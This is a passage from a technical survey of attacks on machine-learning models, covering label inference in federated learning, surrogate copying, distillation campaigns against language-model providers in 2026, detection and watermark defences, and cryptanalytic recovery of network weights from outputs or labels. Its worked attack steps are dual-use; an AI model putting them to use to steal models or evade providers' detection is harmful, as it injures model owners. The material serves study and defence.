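In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different data about the same people. For example, a bank knows which of its customers failed to repay a loan, and an online shop knows what those customers buy. Each party runs its own data through its own network. The shop sends its outputs to the bank, which combines them with its own to predict who will fail to repay. The bank compares these predictions with the labels, which record who did, and tells the shop how to adjust its network without showing it the labels.

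Fu and colleagues (2022) described three ways for the shop to infer them anyway, which the survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) summarises. If the bank adds the two parties' outputs to get the logits, the gradient it returns for each customer is pᵢ − yᵢ, and the negative entry reveals the label. If the bank puts further layers of its own on top, the shop can't read the label from the gradient in this way, but the shop's network has still learned to separate good borrowers from bad ones. The shop can add a final layer to that network, train it on a few customers whose repayment history it knows, and use the result to predict the labels of the rest. A dishonest shop can also make its network learn faster during the joint training, so that the joint model relies on it more and the completed network predicts better.

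The bank can use encryption to keep the gradient for each customer hidden and let the shop see only the sum over a batch. *LEA* (2026), a paper that compares label inference attacks, lists two kinds that still work under these conditions. One of them reconstructs the residuals, the differences r = y − p between labels and predictions. For a logistic regression, the summed gradient is, up to its sign, the sum of each customer's residual times that customer's columns. Suppose a batch has two customers, for whom the shop's columns are (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the sum is (0.1, 0.8):

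r₁ + r₂ = 0.1
2r₂ = 0.8

So r₂ is 0.4 and r₁ is −0.3. A residual is positive only if the label is 1, so the second customer failed to repay and the first repaid. The shop needs at least as many independent columns as the batch has customers, so a bank that uses batches of 1,000 is fairly safe from a shop with 20 columns.

The other kind, gradient inversion, searches for labels that would produce the sum. In *LEA*'s comparison, the version that requires knowing each label's share works only with two classes, whereas reading labels from individual gradients needs no prior knowledge and works with any number of classes.

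The bank could also add noise to the gradients, as a defence called Marvell does, or flip some labels at random before training. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack that gets past both defences by using the networks' intermediate outputs instead of the gradients. A joint model that predicts well has to produce similar intermediate outputs for customers with the same label, and the noise can't prevent that without ruining the model. Decision trees have a similar problem because they sort customers into groups with mostly the same label. A party that sees who is in which group may need only one known label per group to guess the others.

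### Training a copy on the target's answers

A customer who has inputs but no labels can query the target for labels and use them to train a copy, called a surrogate model. Adaptive retraining, in which the current copy helps to choose the next queries, works on deep networks as well as on support vector machines. Random inputs are a poor starting point for deep networks, though, because a bird classifier's output for an image of random noise, for example, carries little useful information.

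The inputs don't have to come from the target's own field, though. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) sent image classifiers photographs from a different distribution than their training data and still got copies that performed well, even with a different architecture. They made a reasonable copy of a commercial image service for as little as $30. A bird classifier given a photograph of a dog still outputs which birds it most resembles, and that gives the attacker some information about the features the classifier uses.

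This works much better with scores than with labels alone. Suppose the target gives an image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the copy currently gives it (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Training on the scores uses the same gradient as before, with the target's probabilities in place of y:

(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1).

When trained on the full scores, the copy stops changing once it matches the target. If the service returns only the label, here the first class, the gradient is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which pushes the copy's probability for that class towards 1, well past the target's 0.7. The copy then has to learn from many other inputs that the target is unsure about this one. With 100 classes, a label carries at most 6.6 bits of information, while a full list of scores carries 99 independent numbers.

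Jagielski and colleagues also used this kind of training. They reduced the number of queries with semi-supervised learning, in which the copy learns from a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones that the attacker never sends to the target. This mainly helps with accuracy, because the true answers don't depend on the target. A copy can learn them from other data, from a public encoder, or from the fact that similar images tend to belong to the same class.

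A copy can learn the target's mistakes only from the target's answers. If two spam filters are each right on 90% of emails and err independently, they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of emails. To agree more often, the copy has to reproduce the target's errors, which depend partly on chance, such as the target's random starting weights. Even an attacker with all the training data therefore can't count on a perfect match. To get a closer match, cryptanalysts try to recover the weights themselves.

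### Distilling a language model

Each token in a language model's answer is a label, so an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 labels. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but most forbid customers to use it to build a competing model.

A competitor generally wants accuracy here and has no use for the teacher's mistakes. It also starts with a capable model, so it can concentrate on the skills that model lacks. The most valuable answers include reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the reasoning can contain thousands of tokens showing how to reach it. Several providers therefore encrypt the reasoning or show only a summary, much as a classifier's owner may withhold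 the scores.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign that had the company's model Claude score answers against a list of criteria. The student could then train by reinforcement learning, trying many answers and becoming more likely to produce those with high scores.

### The accusations of 2026

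Google was the first large provider to publish a case in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make the company's model Gemini write out its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested to Google that somebody wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name a culprit but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

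Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's capabilities with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |

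DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic says it traced the accounts by network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It claims to have linked DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The post summarises this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest beyond its own losses, since the post uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy the company already supported.

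The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 and the White House said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*), and OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. However, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (in Russian). That fits distillation, but K3 could also have picked up the name from the many Claude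 conversations people have posted online.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique.

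Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but as written, the passage can't be right about the original R1.

Later that month, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware.

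On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It then found related activity from over 15,000 users, and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but isn't sure that a single actor was behind all the activity.

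CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more for security reasons. OpenAI also did not say how many attempts succeeded. But independent researchers had reported related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI confirmed those in its own models, so the method was feasible regardless of who used it. The researchers' attacks no longer worked after the providers had acknowledged the report.

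### How much capability a copy gains

None of these figures measures what the students learned. Measuring that would require training the same student with and without the teacher's answers and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. Published experiments with other models give mixed results.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. The copies learned ChatGPT's confident style faster than its knowledge. Human raters found them about as good as ChatGPT, but on tests of particular skills they closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT unless the training answers covered those skills well.

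DeepSeek got a much larger effect by distilling its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, most of which included the reasoning. One was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers.

| Model | Score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition |
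|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen 32B trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The competition has only 30 problems, and DeepSeek had advantages that an outsider lacks, including complete access to the teacher's reasoning. Still, the student reached most of its teacher's performance in this one subject. The two studies are compatible if the students in the second had already learned most of the mathematics and mainly needed training in working through long problems. Facts missing from a student's earlier training are harder to pass on, because each one has to appear in the teacher's answers.

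DeepSeek's experiment used 800,000 examples, fewer than the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax. Those campaigns could therefore have noticeably improved the companies' models at coding or reasoning, if the answers included enough usable reasoning and the companies trained on them. This does not establish the advisory's claim that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' strategy. A student model still needs its own pretraining, typically on trillions of tokens, and even 16 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would total only 16 billion.

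### Monitoring queries

A provider can look for customers whose queries resemble data collection. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that US agencies recommend watching for, such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

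Limits on individual accounts would have caught little in the 2026 cases. The 16,000 requests in OpenAI's case averaged about four per user. The relayed requests that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot averaged 56 per account over ten days, or fewer than six a day, which is normal for a person who uses a chatbot at work. Providers have to link accounts by payment details, timing or the wording of prompts instead. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks harmless alone but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

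Honest customers may look suspicious too, because many companies run automated tasks around the clock with nearly identical prompts. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts will flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. Anthropic's post gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for the company's detectors.

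Detection also takes time, and closing an account doesn't remove the answers the attacker has already collected. Anthropic says it found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

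### Altered answers

A provider can give suspected distillers answers that are less useful for training instead of blocking them. The US agencies recommend this. According to Help Net Security, providers could shorten the reasoning, vary the steps that lead to correct answers, make the style inconsistent, or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. Google says its defences can make student models perform worse, but its report gives no measurements.

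How well this works probably depends on whether the attacker can check the answers. If she asks for computer programs, she can run them and keep those that pass her tests, so faulty ones waste some of her queries but don't damage the student. She can filter answers to mathematics problems with known solutions in the same way. A slightly worse essay or a biased grade is much harder to notice. The agencies say that the accused companies already use elaborate quality checks to detect altered answers.

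As with noisy scores, wrongly flagged customers get the degraded answers too. Varying only the style and the steps leading to the answer does the least harm, since the answers stay correct, but a student model can still learn from them despite the uneven style. Hiding the reasoning from everyone avoids guessing who is honest. But it makes the model less useful to people who want to check how it reached its conclusion, and July's events showed that the hiding can have flaws.

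### Watermarks

A watermark may help a model's owner prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. A common method for language models uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at every position, then makes the model choose tokens from one half slightly more often than usual, which readers don't notice. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 would come from the favoured half, give or take 16. If the owner counts 560, the odds of getting that many by chance are less than one in 10,000.

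A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of this preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that, with access to a model's weights, it can be detected with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. Such a test would be far better evidence about K3 than the name it uses for itself, and would be easier to run because Moonshot chose to release open models.

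The owner of an image classifier can do something similar with deliberate mistakes. Out of every 10,000 queries from a customer, the service secretly picks 50 and answers each with a random wrong label. With 100 classes, a suspected copy that repeats 20 of those mistakes is very unlikely to have done so by chance. The wrong labels raise the error rate for honest customers by up to 0.5 percentage points.

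Both kinds of watermark weaken if the attacker mixes the answers with enough other data, and rewriting text with another model can remove much of the preference for particular tokens. Code and short factual answers are also hard to mark, because they leave the model little choice of words. The owner also has to add the watermark before the copying starts, because it can't mark answers it has already sold.

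## Recovering a neural network's weights from queries

A surrogate model is trained to reproduce the target's answers, but it has its own weights. If the target uses ReLUs, an attacker can also try to recover the target's actual weights. Each neuron puts a sharp bend in the output where the input to its ReLU crosses zero. The bend's position and change in slope depend on the neuron's weights, and anyone who can read the output precisely enough can measure both.

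### A single neuron

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 1).

The output is zero until x reaches 0.5 and then rises by 6 for every unit of x. An attacker can measure the slope at any point by sending two nearby inputs. She finds a slope of 0 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 1, so the output bends somewhere in between. She can locate the bend by repeatedly halving the interval, as in the search for a decision boundary. If there is only one bend, she can also extend the two lines, y = 0 and y = 6x − 3, and calculate that they meet at x = 0.5.

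Cryptographers call an input that makes a neuron's sum zero a critical point of that neuron. A neuron that contributes 3 · max(0, 2x − 1) to the output has its critical point at x = 0.5, where the output's slope changes by 6, the incoming weight, 2, times the outgoing weight, 3. No query can separate the two factors, because 3 · max(0, 2x − 1), 2 · max(0, 3x − 1.5) and 6 · max(0, x − 0.5) are the same function. An attacker doesn't need to separate them, because a copy that uses any of these versions gives the same output.

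A negative factor is different, because it changes the side on which the neuron is active. The function 3 · max(0, 1 − 2x) also bends at 0.5, and its slope also goes up by 6 there, from −6 to 0. In such a small network, the attacker can see which side is flat. In a larger one, other neurons add slopes of their own, and usually neither side is flat. Since

3 · max(0, 2x − 1) = 3 · max(0, 1 − 2x) + 6x − 3,

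the two candidates differ only by a straight line, which the rest of the network might supply. The bend therefore gives her the neuron's weights up to a scale factor, which she can ignore, and a sign, which she has to find in some other way.

### Several inputs

Now suppose the network takes the spam filter's two features, and one of its hidden neurons contributes 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) to the output. The input (0, 0.5) is a critical point of this neuron. The attacker takes a small step d forwards and the same step backwards, and computes

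f(x + d) + f(x − d) − 2f(x).

For any function that is linear near x, the changes from the two steps cancel and the result is zero. Only the neuron at its critical point therefore contributes, as long as no other neuron switches within the step. A step of length ε gives 6ε along x₁ and 3ε along x₂, so the first weight is twice as large as the second, ignoring signs. A diagonal step that raises both features by ε gives 3ε. It would have given 9ε if the two weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite.

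The weights are therefore (2, −1) times an unknown factor. The neuron's sum is zero at (0, 0.5), so the bias is 0.5 times the same factor. Researchers call this result the neuron's signature. The attacker still has to decide between (2, −1) with bias 0.5 and (−2, 1) with bias −0.5, a step called sign recovery.

### Peeling off the layers

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to networks with more than one hidden layer, which most networks have, by treating them like ciphers. A block cipher scrambles a message by alternating secret linear steps with public non-linear ones, much as a network alternates secret weights with ReLUs. Cryptanalysts attack ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and following the difference through the steps. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand this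 attack, and designers of neural networks had never tried to make them resist it.

The attacker starts by recovering the weights of the first hidden layer. She can then compute that layer's outputs for any input, which leaves one fewer layer to recover. She repeats this for each remaining hidden layer until only the output layer is left, which she can recover just by solving equations.

When the attacker finds a bend in the network's output (a critical point), she doesn't know which layer caused it, so she measures a signature at every critical point as if it belonged to the first layer. Critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same signature. The critical points of a deeper neuron form a crease that changes direction wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's crease, so their signatures generally differ, and she discards them for now.

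In deeper layers, the attacker can't change one input of a neuron at a time, because she controls only the inputs of the whole network. Instead, she moves in many random directions and solves a system of equations. On average, half the neurons of the previous layer output zero at any given point, which hides the weights attached to them, so she has to combine partial signatures from several critical points. If one point gives (2, −1, ?) and another gives (?, 3, 1), she multiplies the first by −3 to make the middle entries match, then combines the two to get (−6, 3, 1).

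Small errors in the recovered weights grow from layer to layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov could measure first-layer weights to about one part in a million, but in the second layer the error was a hundred times larger, which could make the third impossible to recover. They solved this with a refinement step that doubles the number of correct digits in the layers recovered so far.

In the following table, 784-128-1 stands for a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output.

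| Network | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 |

Extracting the largest of these networks, which read handwritten digits, took less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues on the 784-32-1 network needed half as many queries, but its largest weight error was 0.3, compared with less than a billionth for the newer attack.

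### Finding the signs

The networks in the table with more than one hidden layer have at most 40 neurons in any layer because the signs were hard to recover. If a layer has few enough neurons compared with the layers before it, the attacker can find inputs that move one neuron up or down and leave the others where they are. Only the upward move affects the output, which reveals the sign. In general the attacker can't control the neurons this well, and in those cases Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tried every combination of signs in the layer. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons and 2²⁵⁶ for 256, which is far more than any computer could test.

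Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the guessing with a measurement they call the neuron wiggle. At a critical point, the attacker nudges the input in the direction that changes the neuron's sum the most, and then in the opposite direction. The ReLU passes the change when the sum becomes positive and blocks it when the sum becomes negative, so the output should change more on the positive side. Both nudges also disturb the other neurons, so a single comparison can mislead, but 200 critical points per neuron were enough in most layers. The last hidden layer needed a separate method, because a neuron with a tiny outgoing weight there barely affects the output on either side.

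They tested this on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. A computer with 256 cores found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes. The experiment covered only the signs, and they relied on the 2020 method for the signatures. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster and colleagues later ran both steps together on networks with no more than 100 neurons in two hidden layers. By then, recovering the signatures took most of the time.

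The method is polynomial, so the number of queries and the running time grow as a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each one. But Canales-Martínez and colleagues present it as a heuristic that should work on ordinary networks, not as a theorem about all of them. It also needs a clear difference between the two sides of a neuron. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that multiply negative sums by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. When every slope in a layer was above 0.9, both nudges passed through the neuron almost equally well, and the wiggle produced many more wrong signs, even with thousands of critical points per neuron.

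### Working from labels alone

When a service returns only labels, an attacker cannot see the bends in its scores. The label changes at the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal, and a point there does not reveal whether a particular hidden neuron is active. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first cryptanalytic attack that uses only labels. The attack worked only for two classes, still guessed the signs, and succeeded on networks with up to four hidden neurons.

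Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, used the shape of the decision boundary instead. The boundary consists of flat pieces and changes direction where a neuron switches. The attacker finds two nearby points on the boundary and continues along the line through them until the boundary bends away. The point where it bends, which the paper calls a dual point, lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's crease.

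Suppose the boundary of a network with the spam filter's features bends at (0, 0.5) and at (1, 2.5). If the same first-layer neuron causes both bends, its crease is the line through them, x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, which gives the signature (2, −1) with bias 0.5. Any two points lie on a line, so the attacker needs a third bend to check that the same neuron caused them. With three features, each bend is a line and the neuron's crease is a plane. Two unrelated lines in space almost never lie in the same plane, so two bends that do very probably come from the same neuron, and together they determine the plane. The same test works in 3,072 dimensions. For deeper layers, the attacker first translates the bends into the outputs of the layers she already knows.

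To find a neuron's sign, the attacker walks along the boundary from a dual point in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend in each. On the neuron's active side, more of the change reaches the later layers, so the values of their neurons change faster and tend to switch sooner. If the target neuron changes by ε and the others in its layer together also change by about ε, the total change is √2 · ε on the active side and ε on the other. This rough calculation predicts a speed ratio of 1.4, and the measured ratio was about 1.2. Each dual point gives one vote for the side with the shorter distance as the active side, and the attacker takes the majority over many dual points. If 65% of the votes are correct, about 100 dual points give 99% certainty, but at 55% the attacker needs about 1,000.

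Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reported extracting a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. An outsider could not have repeated the experiment as they ran it, because their program computed the boundary's direction from the model's own gradients, which saved many queries, and treated the earlier layers as exactly known when it attacked the next one. They also left out the time needed to sort the dual points by neuron, which they estimated at weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, timed a small sample of the comparisons used in this sorting and estimated 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer alone. Faster code would reduce both estimates, but the published attack had never run from start to finish on a network of this size.

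### Neurons that almost never switch

The attack also assumes that the attacker can find at least two dual points for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this assumption fails in deep networks, because some neurons, which they call persistent, are active for practically every input, and others, which they call dead, are active for practically none. An attacker limited to a million queries will probably miss a neuron that switches for fewer than one input in a million.

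Dead neurons do no harm, since they contribute nothing to the output. A persistent neuron does contribute. Suppose one outputs x + 100 for every x between −10 and 10, and a neuron in the next layer computes

max(0, (x + 100) + h − 103),

where h comes from a neuron that the attacker has already recovered. The second neuron really depends on x + h − 3. If she has never seen the first neuron switch and treats it as dead, she tries to explain the second neuron's bends by h alone and gets wrong weights. Ito and colleagues show that missing even one persistent neuron causes errors of this kind in the following layer, and that more precise arithmetic doesn't remove them.

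They trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), sent in random inputs, and recorded how often each neuron was active. For the neurons in each layer that were closest to being always on or always off, the chance of seeing a switch fell exponentially with depth. In a search for a million dual points, the number found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often it switched. The 2024 attack would therefore need exponentially more queries as networks get deeper, and it could never recover a neuron that doesn't switch.

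Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had mentioned neurons that do not help shape the boundary, but considered them unlikely in normally trained networks. They had also found almost dead neurons in their own network that took a very large number of dual points to recover. The measurements by Ito and colleagues are convincing for 20-layer networks and an attacker who starts from random inputs. They do not prove that every label-only attack takes exponential time, because a cleverer attacker might steer her inputs towards a neuron's switching point or find some way around it.

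Ito and colleagues propose a way around it, called cross-layer extraction. The attacker looks for the persistent neuron's contribution in the bends of the next layer, which are easier to find. In the example, she would learn that the second neuron depends on x + h − 3, without learning that the network computes x + 100 on the way. The attack doesn't recover every weight, but her copy matches the target for every input that leaves the persistent neuron switched on, which is nearly all of them.

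### Faster sorting and cheaper signs

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues made sorting dual points by neuron much faster. At each bend, the attacker measures two directions, one at right angles to each of the two flat pieces that meet there. The neuron's direction is always a combination of these two. The four directions from two bends normally span four dimensions, but they span only three if both bends come from the same neuron, because each pair can then be combined to give that neuron's direction. This test uses four vectors, whereas the older one compared about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs. A second method estimates the neuron's direction from each bend separately and compares the estimates. It sorted 2,000 dual points in about a minute, while the older test would have taken 847 hours.

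They then attacked a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using only labels. They recovered the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third. The second layer took just over four hours and 1.8 billion queries. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, they still read gradients from the model to find the dual points. There they recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second.

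Ito, Miura and Todo (September 2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recover neurons' signs without new queries, using only the boundary directions the attacker has already collected. They point out that walking along the boundary is hard for a real attacker, who may mistake measurement noise for a bend or step over two bends at once, and who has to measure the boundary's direction again after each bend in an earlier layer. Their method instead compares the two sides of each neuron's crease. The angle between the boundary and the crease varies more from one dual point to the next on the neuron's active side, where the neuron helps to tilt the boundary, than on its inactive side. With corrections for deeper layers and 50 dual points per neuron, the method recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly in a network with five hidden layers of 128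 neurons.

With this method, Ito and colleagues extracted whole networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Each copy gave the same label as its target on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this figure doesn't measure how well the copies agree with their targets on pictures of digits or clothes. Ito and colleagues believe this is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. An updated version of the 2024 attack by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues also runs from start to finish, but on an artificial network with untrained weights.

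### Unknown architectures and convolutional networks

Nearly all of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the target's number of layers and the number of neurons in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover these numbers along with the weights, provided that the service returns its raw outputs. The attacker guesses a layer's width and continues with the attack. If she guesses 12 and the layer has 10 neurons, the signatures in the next layer end in two zeros, because nothing connects to the two neurons that don't exist. She can count the zeros to see how far off she was. Shen and colleagues recovered several networks completely this way, so keeping the architecture secret does little to protect networks of the kind they studied.

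Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, move one small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on these networks unchanged, since a convolution is a special case of an ordinary layer. But many convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. This adds a second kind of bend, where two values in an area tie for the largest.

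Chen and colleagues handled both kinds using only labels. Because all positions in the picture share one kernel, they could recover it by combining bends from different neurons. They extracted the convolutional part of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, in under 13 hours. This part has only 2,550 weights, excluding biases, but the attack took two billion queries, or about 800,000 per weight.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, infer the architecture from the recovered signatures. In a convolutional layer, a neuron's signature is zero outside the patch of the image that the kernel covers. The patch size gives the kernel size, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. Signatures from raw outputs and from labels look the same, so the method works with either. It recovered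 the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries.

### Completing a partial extraction

An attacker who recovers only some of the neurons can train the rest on the target's outputs. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from October, keeps the recovered weights fixed and fits the remaining ones to the target's labels. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the copies agreed with their targets on 56% and 58% of inputs, which was better than ordinary distillation. This is still a poor result, given that the program used the target's gradients, its hidden values and even some of its true weights to recover the first set of weights.

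On Biswas and colleagues' two smallest networks, agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9%. It remained high when they removed the program's access to the true weights during sign recovery, although more of the signs were then wrong. High agreement on a test set therefore doesn't show that an attacker has found the target's weights.

The label-only experiments differ mainly in how much of the attack the researchers ran without looking inside the target.

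| Experiment | Hidden neurons | What it recovered | Access to the inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 832 | signatures and signs, one layer at a time | gradients, earlier layers |
| Chen and colleagues, MNIST | 256 | signatures of two layers and part of a third | none |
| Ito and colleagues, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 64 or 96 | whole network, except dead and almost dead neurons | none |

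### What protects large models

Attacks that use a network's raw outputs have got further than attacks that use only its predicted labels. Ito and colleagues mention a complete extraction of trained networks from raw outputs, presented in 2026. But the attacks recover each layer using the layers before it, so errors accumulate with depth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect that much deeper networks would require more than the usual 64-bit precision.

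Deployed models often represent numbers with 16 bits or fewer. In the common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.001, so a step of a millionth may not change anything. Services also round the scores they return. In the example with two features, a step of a millionth changes the output by 0.000006, which disappears if the service returns four decimals. An attacker can take larger steps but risks crossing another neuron's crease. Even an attack that uses only labels needs extremely precise inputs. An image service that accepts only 256 brightness levels per pixel doesn't allow this precision, and the restriction doesn't affect honest users because ordinary image files have no finer levels.

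Language models present a more basic obstacle. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed list, so a customer can't take small steps. Most of them also use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, and a smooth function has no critical points. GPT-2 already used one in 2019, although Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote in 2020 that all leading models used ReLU or similar functions with sharp bends. Attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens, multiplies values computed from the input by one another, so the output curves everywhere and the forward and backward steps no longer cancel for the rest of the network. Researchers have adapted the attacks to some other activation functions, but none of the experiments described here involved a model with attention.

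The number of queries would be a problem even for a plain ReLU network. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the second layer took about 300,000 dual points, each requiring some 6,000 queries. At the price Chandrasekaran and colleagues assumed, nine cents for 900 queries, extracting this one layer of 64 neurons would have cost about $180,000. Most of the queries go into measuring the boundary's direction, which takes a separate search for each input dimension. The CIFAR-10 network has 48 times as many input dimensions, so 100,000 dual points would take roughly 29 billion queries, or almost a year at 1,000 queries per second. An attacker who can see raw outputs needs far fewer queries. In 2020, extracting the digit classifier's 100,000 weights took three million.

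Owners may also be able to train networks that resist extraction, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* reports defeating one such defence by better grouping critical points by neuron. Limiting queries is simpler. A limit of a million per customer would stop every label-only attack in the table and affect few honest customers.

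## Recovering weights from power, radiation and memory

Limiting queries works only while the model stays on the owner's server. Many cameras, drones and cars run their models on a chip inside the device, and a customer can query her own camera as often as she likes. She can also open it and measure the power the chip draws or the radiation it gives off. Both depend on the numbers the chip is processing, which include the model's weights.

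### Correlation power analysis

Cryptographers have used such measurements to recover secret keys from smart cards since the 1990s. A common method, correlation power analysis, requires the chip to combine a secret number with a known one. A chip running a neural network does this many times as it multiplies inputs by weights.

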